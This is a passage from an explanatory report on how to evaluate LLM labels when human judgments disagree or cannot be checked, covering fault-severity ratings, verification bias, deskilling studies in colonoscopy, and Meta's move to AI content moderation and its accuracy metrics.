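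LLMs also differ in how they choose when more than one rating seems reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues had models judge whether summaries were fluent. When a model gave a negative rating, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted a positive one ranged from 10 to 53 percent across models. A model can therefore score well on forced choices partly because it resolves doubt in the same direction as people, even if it is worse at recognizing which ratings are reasonable.

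This can change which judge an organization chooses. In one comparison of eight LLMs on toxic comments, forced choices put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30 percent less consistent with people's. Across the 11 tasks and nine LLMs in the published version, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual methods chose judges that performed up to 31 percent worse than the judge chosen by their method. (The first version of the study, under a different title, gave the 34 percent mentioned earlier.)

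These are the largest differences, and the usual methods led to good choices on some tasks. The human response sets were simulated, because people in the original datasets had made only forced choices. The researchers varied how often a person who gave a negative rating would also have accepted a positive one. When this was below roughly 20 to 30 percent, comparing the full spread of forced choices worked almost as well as using response sets. The models are old, so the results are of little use for choosing an LLM today.

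The manufacturer could use this method without relabeling everything. In the experiments, 100 cases with both kinds of answer were enough to estimate the response sets for the rest and choose nearly as good a judge. But engineers would still have to consider every possible rating for those cases, which takes more effort than picking one.

### Who notices when the cases change

A rise in recorded disagreement can also reveal drift, a gradual change in the cases or in how well the rules fit them. Suppose two engineers who normally disagree on 20 percent of reports, or 40 out of 200, both rate every report about a new pump. If they disagree on 70 of the first 200, the increase is very unlikely to be chance, and someone should read those reports. The LLM might rate the same 200 reports with its usual mix of "high" and "low", so its ratings would show no sign of a change.

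A company could bring its engineers back when it suspects a problem, but by then they may be out of practice. Researchers call the loss of ability through reliance on automation "deskilling". *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians using AI, and it concerned colonoscopy.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and the centers used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent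 of 648 after. The margin of error puts the fall between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

Other changes might explain the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to perform almost twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies as before, so the patients and the workload may have changed. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The tool may have made up for only part of the lost skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding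 that AI alone caused the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss in how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

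| Doctors | Before | With the tool | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, though, the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 points, close to the 6-point fall in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Relying on the tool may reduce attention only while people keep using it, in which case the effect would fade once they stopped.

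These results transfer only partly to fault reports. Colonoscopy involves spotting growths on live video, and a laboratory test can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma. Rating a written report requires interpretation, and there may be no equivalent test. The doctors also kept performing colonoscopies throughout both studies, while engineers who hand every rating to an LLM would stop practicing that judgment. Neither study measured the effect of stopping. The manufacturer has reason to test its engineers without assistance occasionally, but it cannot reliably predict how much skill they will lose.

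### When less disagreement is better

Some disagreement is noise, which Thomas and colleagues define as random variation in judgments of the same or very similar cases. They argue that education researchers pay too little attention to it. In the study of TED talks by Imamovic and colleagues, the students often disagreed, while the LLMs' labels matched the trained linguist's best. Most of the students were still learning the theory in a language that was not their own. Keeping all their labels as equally valid perspectives would have preserved a good deal of disagreement that came from inexperience.

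Combining ratings reduces error when raters make unrelated mistakes. If five engineers are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority will be right 94 percent of the time. This requires that the reports they rate have right answers, so it is a better argument for merging labels on questions of fact than on judgment calls.

Consistency also matters when a rating affects people. If 60 percent of nurses would call a patient urgent and 40 percent would not, two identical patients assigned to different nurses would get different ratings 48 percent of the time, so their treatment would depend on who was on duty. A model that rates both the same is fairer in this respect, even if reasonable nurses could defend either rating. But if that rating is wrong, it is wrong for every such patient, which makes an independent check more important.

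Organizations can treat people alike without requiring experts to agree. Appeal courts issue one binding ruling and publish dissenting opinions alongside it. Similarly, the manufacturer could act on one severity rating per report while its engineers keep recording their own ratings for a sample of reports.

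## Fault severity: when the rating decides what gets inspected

The manufacturer sends a mechanic to a pump whose fault is rated "high" and leaves one rated "low" until its next scheduled service. If the "low" rating is wrong, the manufacturer may never find out, because nobody opens the pump.

### How people rate severity

Engineers often rate equipment faults in advance through failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part could fail and how serious the effects would be. Malyi, Shek and colleagues note in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) that this method relies heavily on expert judgment. Someone still has to match each new fault to the list, often from a technician's short note.

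Software teams often rate an incident's severity while they are still trying to fix it. In the conference talk *What Is Incident Severity, but a Lie Agreed Upon?*, Ruppe (2024) asks whether teams argue about severity during the incident and whether they know the difference between their own severity levels.

Security analysts have a more formal method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst answers eight questions about a software vulnerability, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and how much data it exposes. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 4.0 to 6.9 are "medium", 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and higher scores are "critical".

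The formula is exact, but it relies on answers that are judgment calls. Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet read and alter a little data, with effects beyond the vulnerable component. It scores 6.1 if a user first has to do something, such as click a link, and 7.2 if not. If two analysts disagree only about whether a user has to act, one will rate the flaw "medium" and the other "high".

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS. Respondents gave inconsistent answers to three of the CVSS questions, including the one about user interaction, even for very common types of vulnerability. The inconsistency seemed to depend more on the questions than on the respondents' experience. Thirty percent of respondents had never read the CVSS documentation.

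Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68 percent of those people changed at least one severity rating. If each person rated four vulnerabilities and those 68 percent changed only one rating each, 17 percent of the ratings changed, which is still a lot for people rating the same descriptions twice.

### Two organizations and one set of reports

Sorting faults into categories can be just as inconsistent. *Impact of using text classifiers for standardising maintenance data of wind turbines* (Walgern, Beckh and colleagues, 2024) examines how the labeling of maintenance reports affects estimated failure rates. Walgern's doctoral thesis, *Field-data based reliability modelling of wind turbine subsystems* (2025), describes how two organizations labeled the same reports from one wind-farm operator, using the same standard list of turbine parts, and calculated how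 often each subsystem failed.

| Subsystem | Second organization's failure rate divided by the first's |
|---|---|
| Generator switching | 0.71 |
| Lifting gear | 1.77 |
| Drive train | 1.79 |
| Fire extinguishing | 3.5 |

These are the lowest and highest ratios and two in between. The ratios do not show how many failures they are based on, and a few reports can produce a large ratio for a part that rarely fails. The difference for the drive train, which includes the gearbox, probably matters more to anyone planning repairs.

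Walgern gives three reasons for the differences. Some components fit more than one category, and the organizations sometimes chose different ones even though they regularly discussed such cases. They also had to decide what counted as a failure. A fault counted only if a technician had to replace a part to get the turbine working again, but some reports did not make clear whether a replacement was a repair or planned maintenance. Finally, the labelers differed in expertise and got tired. The second organization assigned more converter faults to specific components and fewer to the general converter category, perhaps because it had more specialists in power electronics.

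None of these labels were severity ratings, but vague reports and differences in expertise affect severity ratings too.

### When model labels become the record

*Teaching AI to Read the Room* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Tilt, a company that offers credit and cash advances, had a model classify its software incidents. After about 18 months and 800 incidents, most of the classification fields in Tilt's incident database were empty because engineers who had just fixed a problem at 2 a.m. did not want to fill in six menus.

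Tilt's system sends the engineers' Slack conversation about each resolved incident to Claude, which chooses the cause, the outside vendor, the affected component and the responsible team, among other things. The system filled in these fields for 785 past incidents and now runs every morning. Some of the fields, such as whether Tilt itself caused the incident, are judgment calls, but none are severity ratings.

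The system keeps a record of what it wrote, and uses it to decide what to do with each field:

| State of the field | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Empty | Fills it in |
| Filled by the model and unchanged | May revise it |
| Filled by the model, then changed by a person | Leaves it alone |
| Filled by a person, with no record of a model label | Overwrites it |

The third rule protects corrections. The fourth removes human labels that nobody had influenced, which Tilt could have used to test the model. Anderson defends the fourth rule by pointing out that people also get the first classification wrong, but Tilt could have kept both answers.

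Anderson reports no accuracy figure. Tilt can now say which vendors cause the most incidents, and even imperfect labels may be better for this than empty fields. But if the model tends to label Tilt's own mistakes as vendor faults, the data will overstate how many incidents vendors cause, and Tilt has no other labels to check against.

### Why an uncorrected field is weak evidence

It is tempting to treat a label that nobody has changed as one that people agree with. But a field also stays unchanged if nobody looks at it, or if someone notices a mistake and doesn't bother to fix it. The expected share of labels that people correct is:

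share corrected = share wrong × share of wrong labels someone looks at × chance that the person corrects the error

Suppose the manufacturer's engineers can change the LLM's severity ratings, and they change 40 out of 10,000. Very different error rates could produce this result:

| Ratings that are wrong | Wrong ratings someone looks at | Chance of a correction | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 40 |
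| 400 | 20% | 50% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 40 |

The company can't distinguish between these cases using only the corrections. The last row may be the most realistic for a company like Tilt, because engineers who would not fill in a field have little reason to check one that is already filled in. An engineer who does check may still be anchored by the model's answer. The corrections are useful as examples of the model's mistakes, but they give little indication of how many mistakes went uncorrected.

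### Scoring models against other models

Researchers have also used model labels as the reference for maintenance records. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models*, had a range of models classify more than 400 wind-turbine maintenance logs by type of work and type of problem. They scored each model twice, once by its agreement with GPT-5, a leading model, and once by its agreement with the most common answer among all the models. Checking the labels against experts was outside the project's scope.

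| Model | F1 against GPT-5 | Agreement with the models' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.73 | 0.87 |

GPT-5's perfect score only means that it agreed with itself. Measured against the consensus, it did worse than the two smaller models in its family. It may have been right where the others shared a mistake, or it may have had unusual tendencies, and we can't tell which from the table. The same problem affects the models' confidence scores. Malyi and colleagues call some of them trustworthy because confidence rose with F1, but F1 here measures agreement with GPT-5.

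They chose these measures partly because experts are inconsistent, and cite the two organizations' failure rates as evidence. (They describe the difference as over 300 percent, but 3.5 times as many failures is 250 percent more.) A single model avoids such disagreement only by applying the same interpretation of an ambiguous category to every case. Malyi and colleagues recommend using the models to assist human experts, not to replace them.

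In November 2026, the same team published a much larger study, in which GPT-5.4 labeled 16,316 maintenance records from 280 turbines. The workflow accepted a label if the model reported high confidence and did not flag the record for human review. This time Malyi and colleagues also checked the labels for a probability sample of 800 records against the original text. They approved 94.8 percent of the labels for the affected system but only 77.5 percent of those for how the part had failed, which required more interpretation.

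This is much better evidence than agreement with another model. However, where the workflow had kept an existing specific label, that label passed the assessment unless the text contradicted it, so several labels could pass for the same vague note. The assessment also shows only whether a label fits what the technician wrote, and the technician may have been wrong about the fault.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) started with human labels instead. Two people independently labeled a sample of 460 public incident reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, about 15 percent of the total. They discussed their differences, and a third person decided any that remained.

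On Amazon's reports, adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy against these labels from 83 to 99 percent for the incident's location, but lowered it from 90 to 68 percent for the category of service. A company that checked only factual fields, such as location, would have adopted the examples without noticing that they made its classifications worse.

### Which faults do models call critical?

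Models can disagree widely about severity. In *Collaborative AI Agents and Critics for Fault Detection and Cause Analysis*, Alam and Shu (2026) asked six small open models to rate faults in data from a computer network as critical or non-critical. Llama 3.2 rated 4,524 faults as critical, while Granite 3.2 rated 10. Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed on only 154 critical faults.

Some of the explanations were wrong. Granite rated one fault critical, citing a "high reliability metric (255)" as evidence of a failure. On this equipment, 255 is the best possible value, and in another case Granite had treated it as a sign of normal operation.

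Alam and Shu could check whether a fault had occurred because the dataset records when people unplugged cables or switched off ports. Measured against those records, a conventional classifier was 96 percent accurate and Llama 3.2 was at most 59 percent accurate. They report no reference for severity, so we can't tell whether 4,524 or 10 was closer to the truth. Only other models checked the severity ratings.

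These models are far weaker than current ones, which would probably disagree less. The result still shows how much can depend on the choice of model. If a network operator investigated only critical faults, it would investigate thousands with one model and almost none with another.

### How selective checking hides missed faults

Selective checking occurs when people use a label to choose which cases to examine, so they miss some of the label's errors. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when doctors are more likely to order a definitive test for patients whose first test was positive.

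Suppose a thorough inspection would settle whether a fault is severe, and that 1,000 of the manufacturer's 10,000 reports describe severe faults. The LLM is right on 9,000 reports, as before:

| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM rates "high" | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| LLM rates "low" | 300 | 8,300 | 8,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The LLM rates 700 of the 1,000 severe faults "high", so its sensitivity is 70 percent. But the company inspects only the 1,400 faults rated "high", and finds that 700 are severe and 700 are false alarms. The 300 severe faults that the LLM missed never enter the data. Every severe fault the company knows about was therefore rated "high", so it measures the LLM's sensitivity as 100 percent.

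Inspecting a few low-rated faults at random only slightly lowers this figure, unless the company corrects for how few it inspected. If S is the true sensitivity and f is the share of low-rated faults that mechanics inspect, then:

measured sensitivity = S / [S + f(1 − S)]

| Low-rated faults inspected | Missed faults found | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 15 | 97.9% |
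| 20% | 60 | 92.1% |
| All | 300 | 70% |

The company inspects all high-rated faults, so its finding that half of them are severe is still correct. It therefore knows about the false alarms, which cost it money, but knows almost nothing about the missed faults. Managers will naturally try to reduce the false alarms because those are the errors they can see.

Suppose they change the prompt so that the LLM is more reluctant to rate a fault "high":

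| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faults inspected | 1,400 | 800 |
| Severe faults found | 700 | 500 |
| Share of inspected faults that are severe | 50% | 62.5% |
| Measured sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Severe faults missed | 300 | 500 |
| True sensitivity | 70% | 50% |

The company can see only the first four rows. The drop in severe faults could be a concern, or it could mean that the machines are in better condition. Otherwise, the new prompt looks like a clear improvement, with fewer inspections and a smaller share of false alarms, but the LLM now misses half of the severe faults.

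The same records would also mislead the company about a replacement for the LLM. Suppose a new system finds 900 of the 1,000 severe faults: 650 of the 700 that the LLM found and 250 of the 300 it missed. Tested on the 700 known severe faults, the new system has a sensitivity of 92.9 percent, compared with 100 percent for the LLM. If the company also assumes that uninspected faults were minor, it will count the 250 additional severe faults as false alarms. The comparison favors the LLM because its ratings decided which faults were inspected. This would happen even if a mechanic judged every inspected fault correctly, so unlike circular evaluation, it does not require the reference to contain the model's own answers.

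Human ratings cause the same problem if they determine what gets inspected. But different engineers miss different faults, while one LLM rating every report will tend to miss the same kinds.

Selection can also happen when someone builds a dataset. The 16,316 records that Malyi and colleagues used came from a search for work that staff had labeled corrective or predictive. When the team read the records, they found that some were really routine maintenance or inspections. The search would have missed the opposite mistake, a repair that staff had labeled routine maintenance.

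The US National Vulnerability Database has recently become more selective too. NIST, the standards agency that runs it, used to try to analyze every reported vulnerability and add details such as a severity score. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that the agency had struggled to keep up for more than two years. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and the agency now prioritizes those that meet certain criteria. It still lists the others, but marks them "lowest priority" and does not analyze them immediately. This is a reasonable use of limited staff, but NIST will not be able to tell from the analyses it does carry out how many serious vulnerabilities it has put in the lowest category.

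### Outcomes that can correct a rating

What happens to a machine later can reveal a wrong rating even if nobody inspected the fault at the time. Three kinds of outcome are especially useful, each with its own weakness:

| Outcome | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A fault rated "low" stopped the machine | The failure may have a different cause |
| Downtime | How much the failure disrupted production | A minor fault can stop a machine for weeks if a spare part is unavailable |
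| Repair findings | What was wrong inside the machine | They exist only if someone opened it |

If a missed fault takes a year to cause a failure, the company may have replaced the LLM before it finds out how good the ratings were.

They are also incomplete. A severe fault might not cause a failure during the period the company studies, and the company may not connect a failure to an earlier report. Malyi and colleagues point out that work orders record what technicians did, so establishing when a turbine failed and for how long also requires sensor data and alarm logs. Deciding what counts as a failure can also be a judgment call, as the two organizations that labeled the same turbine reports found.

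The hardest problem is that repairs change the outcome. Suppose 60 percent of severe faults cause a failure within a year if nobody repairs them, compared with 2 percent of minor faults. The company repairs every fault rated "high", which lowers the risk to 2 percent, and leaves the rest:

| | Faults | Failures within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "high", severe, repaired | 700 | 14 |
| Rated "high", minor, repaired | 700 | 14 |
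| Rated "low", severe, not repaired | 300 | 180 |
| Rated "low", minor, not repaired | 8,300 | 166 |

The LLM's "high" ratings prevented about 400 failures by deciding which faults were inspected. As a result, only 2 percent of the faults rated "high" led to a failure, compared with 4 percent of those rated "low". An analyst who judged the ratings by the failures would wrongly conclude that the LLM had them backward.

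Failures among low-rated faults are easier to interpret because no repair interfered, but nearly half of them (166 of 346) followed a correct "low" rating. If the company investigated all 346 and correctly identified the 180 severe faults, it would know of 880 severe faults, including the 700 the LLM found. The LLM's measured sensitivity would be 79.5 percent, much closer to the true 70 percent, but the company still wouldn't know about 120 severe faults that the LLM missed.

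Repair findings avoid some of this difficulty, because a mechanic can describe a worn bearing before it fails. But the mechanic may have read the LLM's rating first, and replacing the bearing makes it harder for anyone else to check the description.

### What a separately produced record adds

Companies often keep records for other purposes that can serve as a check. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) used GE Aerospace parts transactions to label 5,792 repairs of one kind of cockpit display. Each reference label recorded which assembly the workshop had replaced. No one had to read the written reports to produce these labels, so a misleading report could not affect the classifier and the reference in the same way.

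Each repair had three written descriptions. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier, a small neural network and not an LLM, separately on each one:

| Text | When someone wrote it | F1, averaged over four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's fault report | Before the workshop saw the display | 0.33 |
| Technician's report | After diagnosis | 0.78 |
| Description of the repair | During or after the repair | 0.91 |

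The choice of text mattered far more than the choice of model, which changed the score by at most 0.09. The later texts contain information that did not exist when the customer reported the fault, and the last one may name the replaced part. Ihshaish and colleagues therefore argue that an evaluation should use only the information available at the time of the decision. If the manufacturer's LLM has to rate faults from a technician's first note, a test that includes the repair report will make the LLM look much better than it is. The repair report should instead be used as evidence for the reference label.

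A separate record can also be wrong. In an earlier version of the test data, with 1,279 repairs, the classifier's labels for the technicians' reports differed from the parts transactions in 168 cases. GE's maintenance engineers reviewed all 168 and attributed 126 to a conflict between the technician's report and the transactions, 35 to the classifier, and 7 to faults outside the four classes. Judged against the transactions alone, the classifier was wrong on 13 percent of repairs, but the engineers found that it had clearly misread the report on only about 3 percent.

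The lower figure may be too generous. The engineers saw the classifier's answer while reviewing each case, and Ihshaish and colleagues acknowledge that it may have influenced them. A conflict between two records also doesn't show which is wrong. The technician may have described one assembly and the workshop replaced another, in which case a company using the classifier to order spare parts would still have ordered the wrong one. The engineers did not review the 1,111 repairs on which the classifier and the transactions agreed, so they would have missed any errors the two shared.

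For the manufacturer, parts orders and production logs could play a similar role. They can show that a fault rated "low" led to an emergency order or a stopped production line, which gives an engineer a reason to recheck the rating. Neither records severity directly, since the failure of a cheap seal can be more serious than the failure of an expensive motor.

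## Content moderation: error rates without an independent answer

When a moderator wrongly leaves up a post, no later event shows that the post broke the rules. By contrast, a pump with a wrongly rated fault may eventually break down, which gives the manufacturer a chance to discover the mistake.

### How a platform decides that a post breaks its rules

In content moderation, policy staff write the rules, and a reviewer or an automated system applies them to a post. Quality reviewers then relabel a sample of those posts. At Meta, two people may label the same post, with a third as tiebreaker, according to the company's explanation of its *Precision* measure (2025). If the user appeals, someone reviews the post again.

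At every stage of review after the first, the same post is read again under the same rules. When a senior reviewer overrules a junior one, the platform treats the senior reviewer's decision as correct because of their position. A court can decide whether a post is illegal, but that is a different question from whether it breaks the platform's rules. The harm a post causes doesn't show whether it breaks the rules either, since some permitted posts cause great distress and some prohibited insults don't bother their targets.

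Moderators can check some violations against outside evidence. A celebrity can say whether an account is theirs, and a bank can confirm that a login page is fake. For harassment, hate speech or incitement, the only evidence is usually someone's reading of the post.

Platforms estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts, by labeling a sample, so the estimate can change when reviewers label differently, even if the posts stay the same. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rises from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, an increase of about half. Meta attributes this to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labeled the samples. The new labels may well be more accurate, but Meta's only evidence for that is its own judgment that the training improved.

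### From OpenAI's method to Meta's program

In OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), the company proposed using an LLM both to label posts and to improve the rules. Search Engine Journal and SiliconANGLE (2023) describe the steps:

1. Policy experts write guidelines and label a set of examples.
2. GPT-4 labels the same examples from the guidelines, without seeing the experts' answers.
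3. The experts examine the differences and ask GPT-4 to explain its labels.
4. They clarify any wording that caused confusion, then repeat the process.

In OpenAI's demonstration, an expert decided that one example promoted non-violent harm, while GPT-4 found no violation. Such a disagreement can mean that GPT-4 made a mistake or that the policy is vague. According to OpenAI, the method shortens the policy revision cycle from months to hours.

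The experts label first, so their initial labels are independent of the model. But they then revise the policy until GPT-4 agrees with them on the same examples, so the final agreement is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would label new posts. A fair test needs new examples, labeled by experts who have not seen the model's answers. The experts may also drift toward rules that are easy for the model to apply. For example, a ban on listed slurs is easier to apply than a ban on degrading language, but it allows degrading posts that contain no slur.

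The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained moderators, but well-trained moderators beat it in every area, often by a small margin. That comparison is now three years old. In May 2025, Meta wrote that LLMs were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2025).

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied Meta's moderators. Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and to keep people in charge of the highest-risk decisions.

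Meta's early published results came mostly from areas with some outside evidence. The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and user reports of impersonation fell by more than 80 percent for the most impersonated celebrities. The systems also caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The solicitation result depends much more than the others on who decided what was prohibited.

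*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), heise online's summary of a Financial Times story, reports that by June LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. Meta planned to raise the share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The Financial Times reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year, but Meta says its reason for the change is quality.

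In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). One employee said users with complicated cases now found it much harder to reach someone who could help (Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026).

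These employees saw the problems from inside but could not say how common the mistakes were. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Its count probably depends on which cases it hears about, and doesn't measure how many takedowns were wrong.

### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" could mean

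Meta responded to the employees' criticism with a test result. It said that its newer systems make on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 percent more "actual violations". Both figures are relative, and Meta did not define "mistake" in the statement.

Suppose a test includes 1,000 violating posts. People remove 900 of them, along with 100 posts that broke no rule. The model finds 10 percent more violations, or 990. How many acceptable posts it removes depends on what counts as a mistake:

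| Meaning of "mistakes" | People's mistakes | Model's mistakes | Acceptable posts the model removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 100 | 87 | 87 |
| Wrong removals and missed violations | 200 | 174 | 164 |

Meta's wording suggests the first meaning. Under the second, the same two percentages would be compatible with 64 percent more wrong removals.

Someone also had to judge which decisions were mistakes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares a system's decisions with those of "our most experienced reviewers" before deployment. It doesn't say whether the 13 percent came from such a comparison, or whether the reviewers had seen the model's answers.

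Even slight anchoring could produce a difference of this size. Suppose the model and ordinary reviewers disagree on 200 posts, and experienced reviewers who saw neither answer would side with each 100 times, making the two equally accurate on these posts. If seeing the model's answers changes the experienced reviewers' minds on 7 of the 100 posts where they would have overruled it, the model would appear to make 93 mistakes and the ordinary reviewers 107, a difference of 13 percent. There is no evidence that this happened at Meta, but the suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had a far larger effect.

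The result also depends on which people the model is compared with, as OpenAI's results showed. A model can outperform hurried contractors without matching policy specialists. Meta also trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. If the experienced reviewers follow the same conventions as the reviewers who decided those appeals, a model that copied a mistaken convention will score well when measured against them.

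Meta's newer systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Neither the statement nor the account of its tests breaks the 13 percent average down by policy or language, though the account gives separate results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation. If 90 percent of people's mistakes in the test were in major languages, where the model made 20 percent fewer, and the rest were in smaller languages, where it made 50 percent more, the model would still make 13 percent fewer mistakes overall. Meta's average and its employees' complaints about other languages could therefore both be accurate.

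It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta had given the same percentages by June, when it was telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. In November, it attributed them to its "latest tests".

Soon after the March announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation, asked for more evidence. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits but called for regular audits and independent oversight. They also urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

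### What precision shows

Meta publishes one regular estimate of its mistakes, called precision. This is the share of the posts it acted against that broke the rules, as judged by people who relabel a sample of them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the averages at the end of June 2026 are about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram.

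Meta also expresses these errors as a share of everything people post, which makes them look much smaller. It wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of posts made in the third quarter of 2025. Out of 200 billion posts, 0.1 percent would be 200 million.

Average precision can hide low precision under a particular policy. Suppose a platform removes 300 million posts for spam with 95 percent precision and 8 million for inciting violence with 70 percent precision. Its overall precision is 94 percent, although 30 percent of the removals for incitement are wrong. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) gives a similar reason for estimating wrong removals separately for each type of harm before adding them up, but the precision figures Meta highlights are global averages.

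Meta acted against every post in a precision sample. A labeler who knows this also knows the original decision, even if the screen does not show it. Meta could hide the decision by mixing in posts that it left up, but it doesn't say in its explanation of precision whether it does.

Precision also doesn't measure how many violations a platform leaves up. Suppose a platform has a million posts, 12,000 of which break its rules on a careful reading. It removes 10,000 posts, including 1,000 that broke no rule, so its precision is 90 percent. It leaves up the other 3,000 violations, but its precision would still be 90 percent if it had left up 30,000.

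### Appeals as a check

People who appeal have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and they usually know what they meant by a post. But many users never appeal, because they don't know how, don't think it's worth the trouble, or expect to lose.

Suppose 20 percent of the users whose posts the imaginary platform wrongly removed appeal, along with 5 percent of those whose posts broke the rules. The platform receives 650 appeals, 200 of them justified. If its reviewers decide all of them correctly, they reverse 2 percent of the platform's removals and uphold 31 percent of the appeals. Neither figure is close to the 10 percent of removals that were wrong. If the platform made appealing harder and half as many wronged users appealed, the share of removals reversed would fall to 1 percent, even though the moderation was no better.

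Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes counts of appealed and restored posts. Meta also restores posts when it finds its own mistakes, so the number restored is not the number of successful appeals.

Even when appeals clearly identify a moderation error, the platform may not correct it. Meta once added a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to a database of images that its systems removed automatically. The Verge reported that 215 people appealed and 98 percent of them won, but the image stayed in the database until the Oversight Board took up the case.

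Posts that break the rules but stay up rarely appear in appeals data, because the people who posted them have no reason to appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, partly addresses this by letting people who reported a post challenge a decision to leave it up. Posts that nobody reports are still missing from the data.

Appeals are a much weaker check if a model decides them too. Suppose the model that removed the posts also reviews the 200 justified appeals and repeats its mistake in 90 percent of them. It restores 20 posts instead of 200, so the reversal rate falls from 2 to 0.2 percent. The platform appears more accurate, but it has made the same wrong removals and corrected fewer of them. If it then trains the next model on these decisions, as Meta has done with human decisions, that model will learn the same mistakes.

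Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it does not say the same about individual posts in its description of the new systems. Human reviewers usually handled users' appeals at the time of the June reports, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story. In the EU, all but the smallest platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on such complaints and may not decide them by automation alone. A reviewer may still approve a model's suggestion under this rule.

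The Oversight Board has also urged Meta to tell users when AI is involved in a decision, LatestLY reports. With that information, outsiders could begin to compare how often decisions by people and by models are reversed.

### Measuring the violations that remain

A platform can estimate prevalence from a random sample of views, which includes posts that no user or automated system has flagged. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) calls prevalence the company's most important metric because it shows the violations Meta missed.

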